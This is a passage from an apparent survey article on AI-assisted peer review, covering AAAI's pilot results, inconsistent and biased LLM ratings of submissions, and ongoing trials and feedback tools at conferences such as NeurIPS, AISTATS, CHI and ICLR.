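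Of the reviewers and chairs who answered, 46.6% said the AI had found a concern that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had overlooked something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, they most often complained that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly.

These results come from a small, self-selected group. Authors submitted 575 responses about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers. They also knew which reviews were AI-generated, so their opinions of AI may have affected their ratings.

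Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on known errors. An LLM inserted 783 flaws, one at a time, into papers from the previous conference, and another LLM judged whether each review had identified the flaw.

| Type of flaw | Single prompt | AAAI's system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
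| All | 43% | 64% |

The extra stages clearly helped, but the test didn't count false alarms. A system that lists 30 possible problems will find more planted flaws than one that lists five, while giving authors more false alarms to deal with. LLMs may also be better at spotting errors that another LLM made up than errors people actually make.

In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the bioinformatician Heng Li (2026) objects to such conclusions from an author's perspective. Li points out that AAAI did not require authors to answer the AI review point by point, whereas journal authors usually must answer every comment, whoever wrote it. Li once saw an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on one paper. A list that long is a mild nuisance if authors can ignore it, but could take weeks to answer if they can't.

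Li found no study of how AI reviews affect a standard review cycle. AAAI's pilot couldn't measure that effect, even for conferences, because every paper received an AI review, leaving no comparison group.

### Inconsistent scores

AAAI avoided a serious problem by leaving out scores. Leysen and colleagues had six AI systems rate the same 150 ICLR 2027 submissions, after replacing each paper's disclosure section with a statement that the authors had used no AI.

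| AI reviewer | Mean rating (0–10) | Papers rated weak accept or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 8.43 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | 7% |

(Jev returns probabilities for each possible answer instead of writing text.) A conference could correct for generous or harsh models by using rankings, but the systems also ranked the papers differently. The correlation between two systems' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings.

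The same model can also give the same paper different scores. In October, researchers at the University of Auckland had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score every time for only 56.5% of the papers. Voss considers this a failure at the most basic task. That seems harsh, since the models' scores stayed within one point for at least 91.5% of papers, and Voss gives no comparable figure for people reviewing the same paper ten times.

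Newer or differently instructed models may be more consistent. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on open research problems, had two models grade the agents' reports four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade each time for 86.5% of the reports, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Consistent grades can still be wrong, however. On some criteria, GPT-6 Astra's grades were perfectly consistent partly because it failed every report.

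Leysen and colleagues also tested whether AI reviewers give lower ratings to papers that honestly disclose AI use. They replaced only the disclosure section of each submission and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI systems. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings. Three of the systems gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, and all six gave lower average ratings when it said that AI had done everything.

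In a simulation where one AI reviewer chose the papers, some accepted papers lost their places when the same system simply reviewed them again. The significant penalties for agent use raised the share that lost their places by 8 to 18 percentage points. Such penalties would give authors a reason to understate what their agents did. Conferences that use AI reviewers can largely avoid this by removing the disclosure section before the AI reads the paper.

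The study used low-cost settings, so most of the models did little or no reasoning before giving a rating. AAAI's system worked in several stages and might rate papers more consistently, but it wasn't asked for scores. Until someone shows that it does, the evidence is a good reason to keep AI scores out of decisions, but a weaker reason to reject written comments that a person can check.

STOC's reviewers know the authors' names and are allowed to use LLMs, which could introduce another bias. Leysen and colleagues cite two studies in which LLM reviewers rated identical manuscripts higher when the authors came from prestigious institutions, though another study didn't find this in every case. It would help if reviewers removed the names before asking an LLM for comments.

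### Trials without results so far

AISTATS limits its AI reviews for 2027 to factual correctness, a narrower scope than AAAI's. Human reviewers can't see the AI reviews while writing their own, which prevents them from copying the AI's criticisms and lets the organisers compare what people and the AI found independently. Authors receive the AI reviews with the human ones, and reviewers and area chairs can use them in the discussion that follows.

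At EMNLP 2026, researchers are using a voluntary, anonymous survey to study how useful and accurate AI-written reviews are. According to UT Austin's *Study Details* (2026), taking part does not affect decisions about papers.

The NeurIPS 2026 experiment, which compares reviewers working with and without an LLM, could provide stronger evidence. It includes only reviewers who agreed to take part and papers whose authors agreed. NeurIPS records everything reviewers ask the LLM and its answers, so the organisers can see how reviewers used it, whereas ICML had to rely on detectors and people's memories. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which ones involved an LLM. Neither NeurIPS nor EMNLP appears to have published results yet.

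CHI is using software to support its 2027 review process, but not to write reviews. One tool checks that submissions are complete, another suggests suitable reviewers, and a third helps people decide on desk rejections. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also describes an AI report that would assess papers against a rubric, but CHI is not using it in reviewing for 2027.

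Cox and colleagues say that no AI system will decide whether CHI accepts a paper, but acknowledge that a "human in the loop" is not a sufficient safeguard by itself. People also need to know what the software does and what to do when they disagree with it. This matters most for the desk-rejection tool, because an overworked chair could easily accept its suggestions without reading the paper closely. CHI plans to report on the tools after the conference.

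### Feedback for authors and reviewers

Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors comments before reviewers see their work. For ICLR 2027, each author could have one paper checked, and no paper could go through the tool twice. Google promised not to train on the papers and to delete them within a week of the program's end.

Andreas and colleagues report that 94% of participants in an earlier trial at STOC found the feedback helpful. At ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results ran new experiments because of it. The people offering the tool collected these self-reports, which don't show whether reviewers preferred the revised papers. The tool may spare reviewers some obvious mistakes, but it won't reduce the number of papers they receive.

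Conferences can also use AI to give feedback on reviews. ACL Rolling Review has tested a tool called REVAS that flags possible problems in a review, such as departures from its guidelines. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* warns that a flagged review may be fine and an unflagged one may be poor.

ICLR tried something similar in 2025, in a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews. Kim and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who didn't know which reviews had changed found the revised ones more informative. This is better evidence than a satisfaction survey, and the reviewers still had to form their own opinions. But revising a review takes time, so this kind of feedback improves the work of overloaded reviewers without reducing their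 workload.
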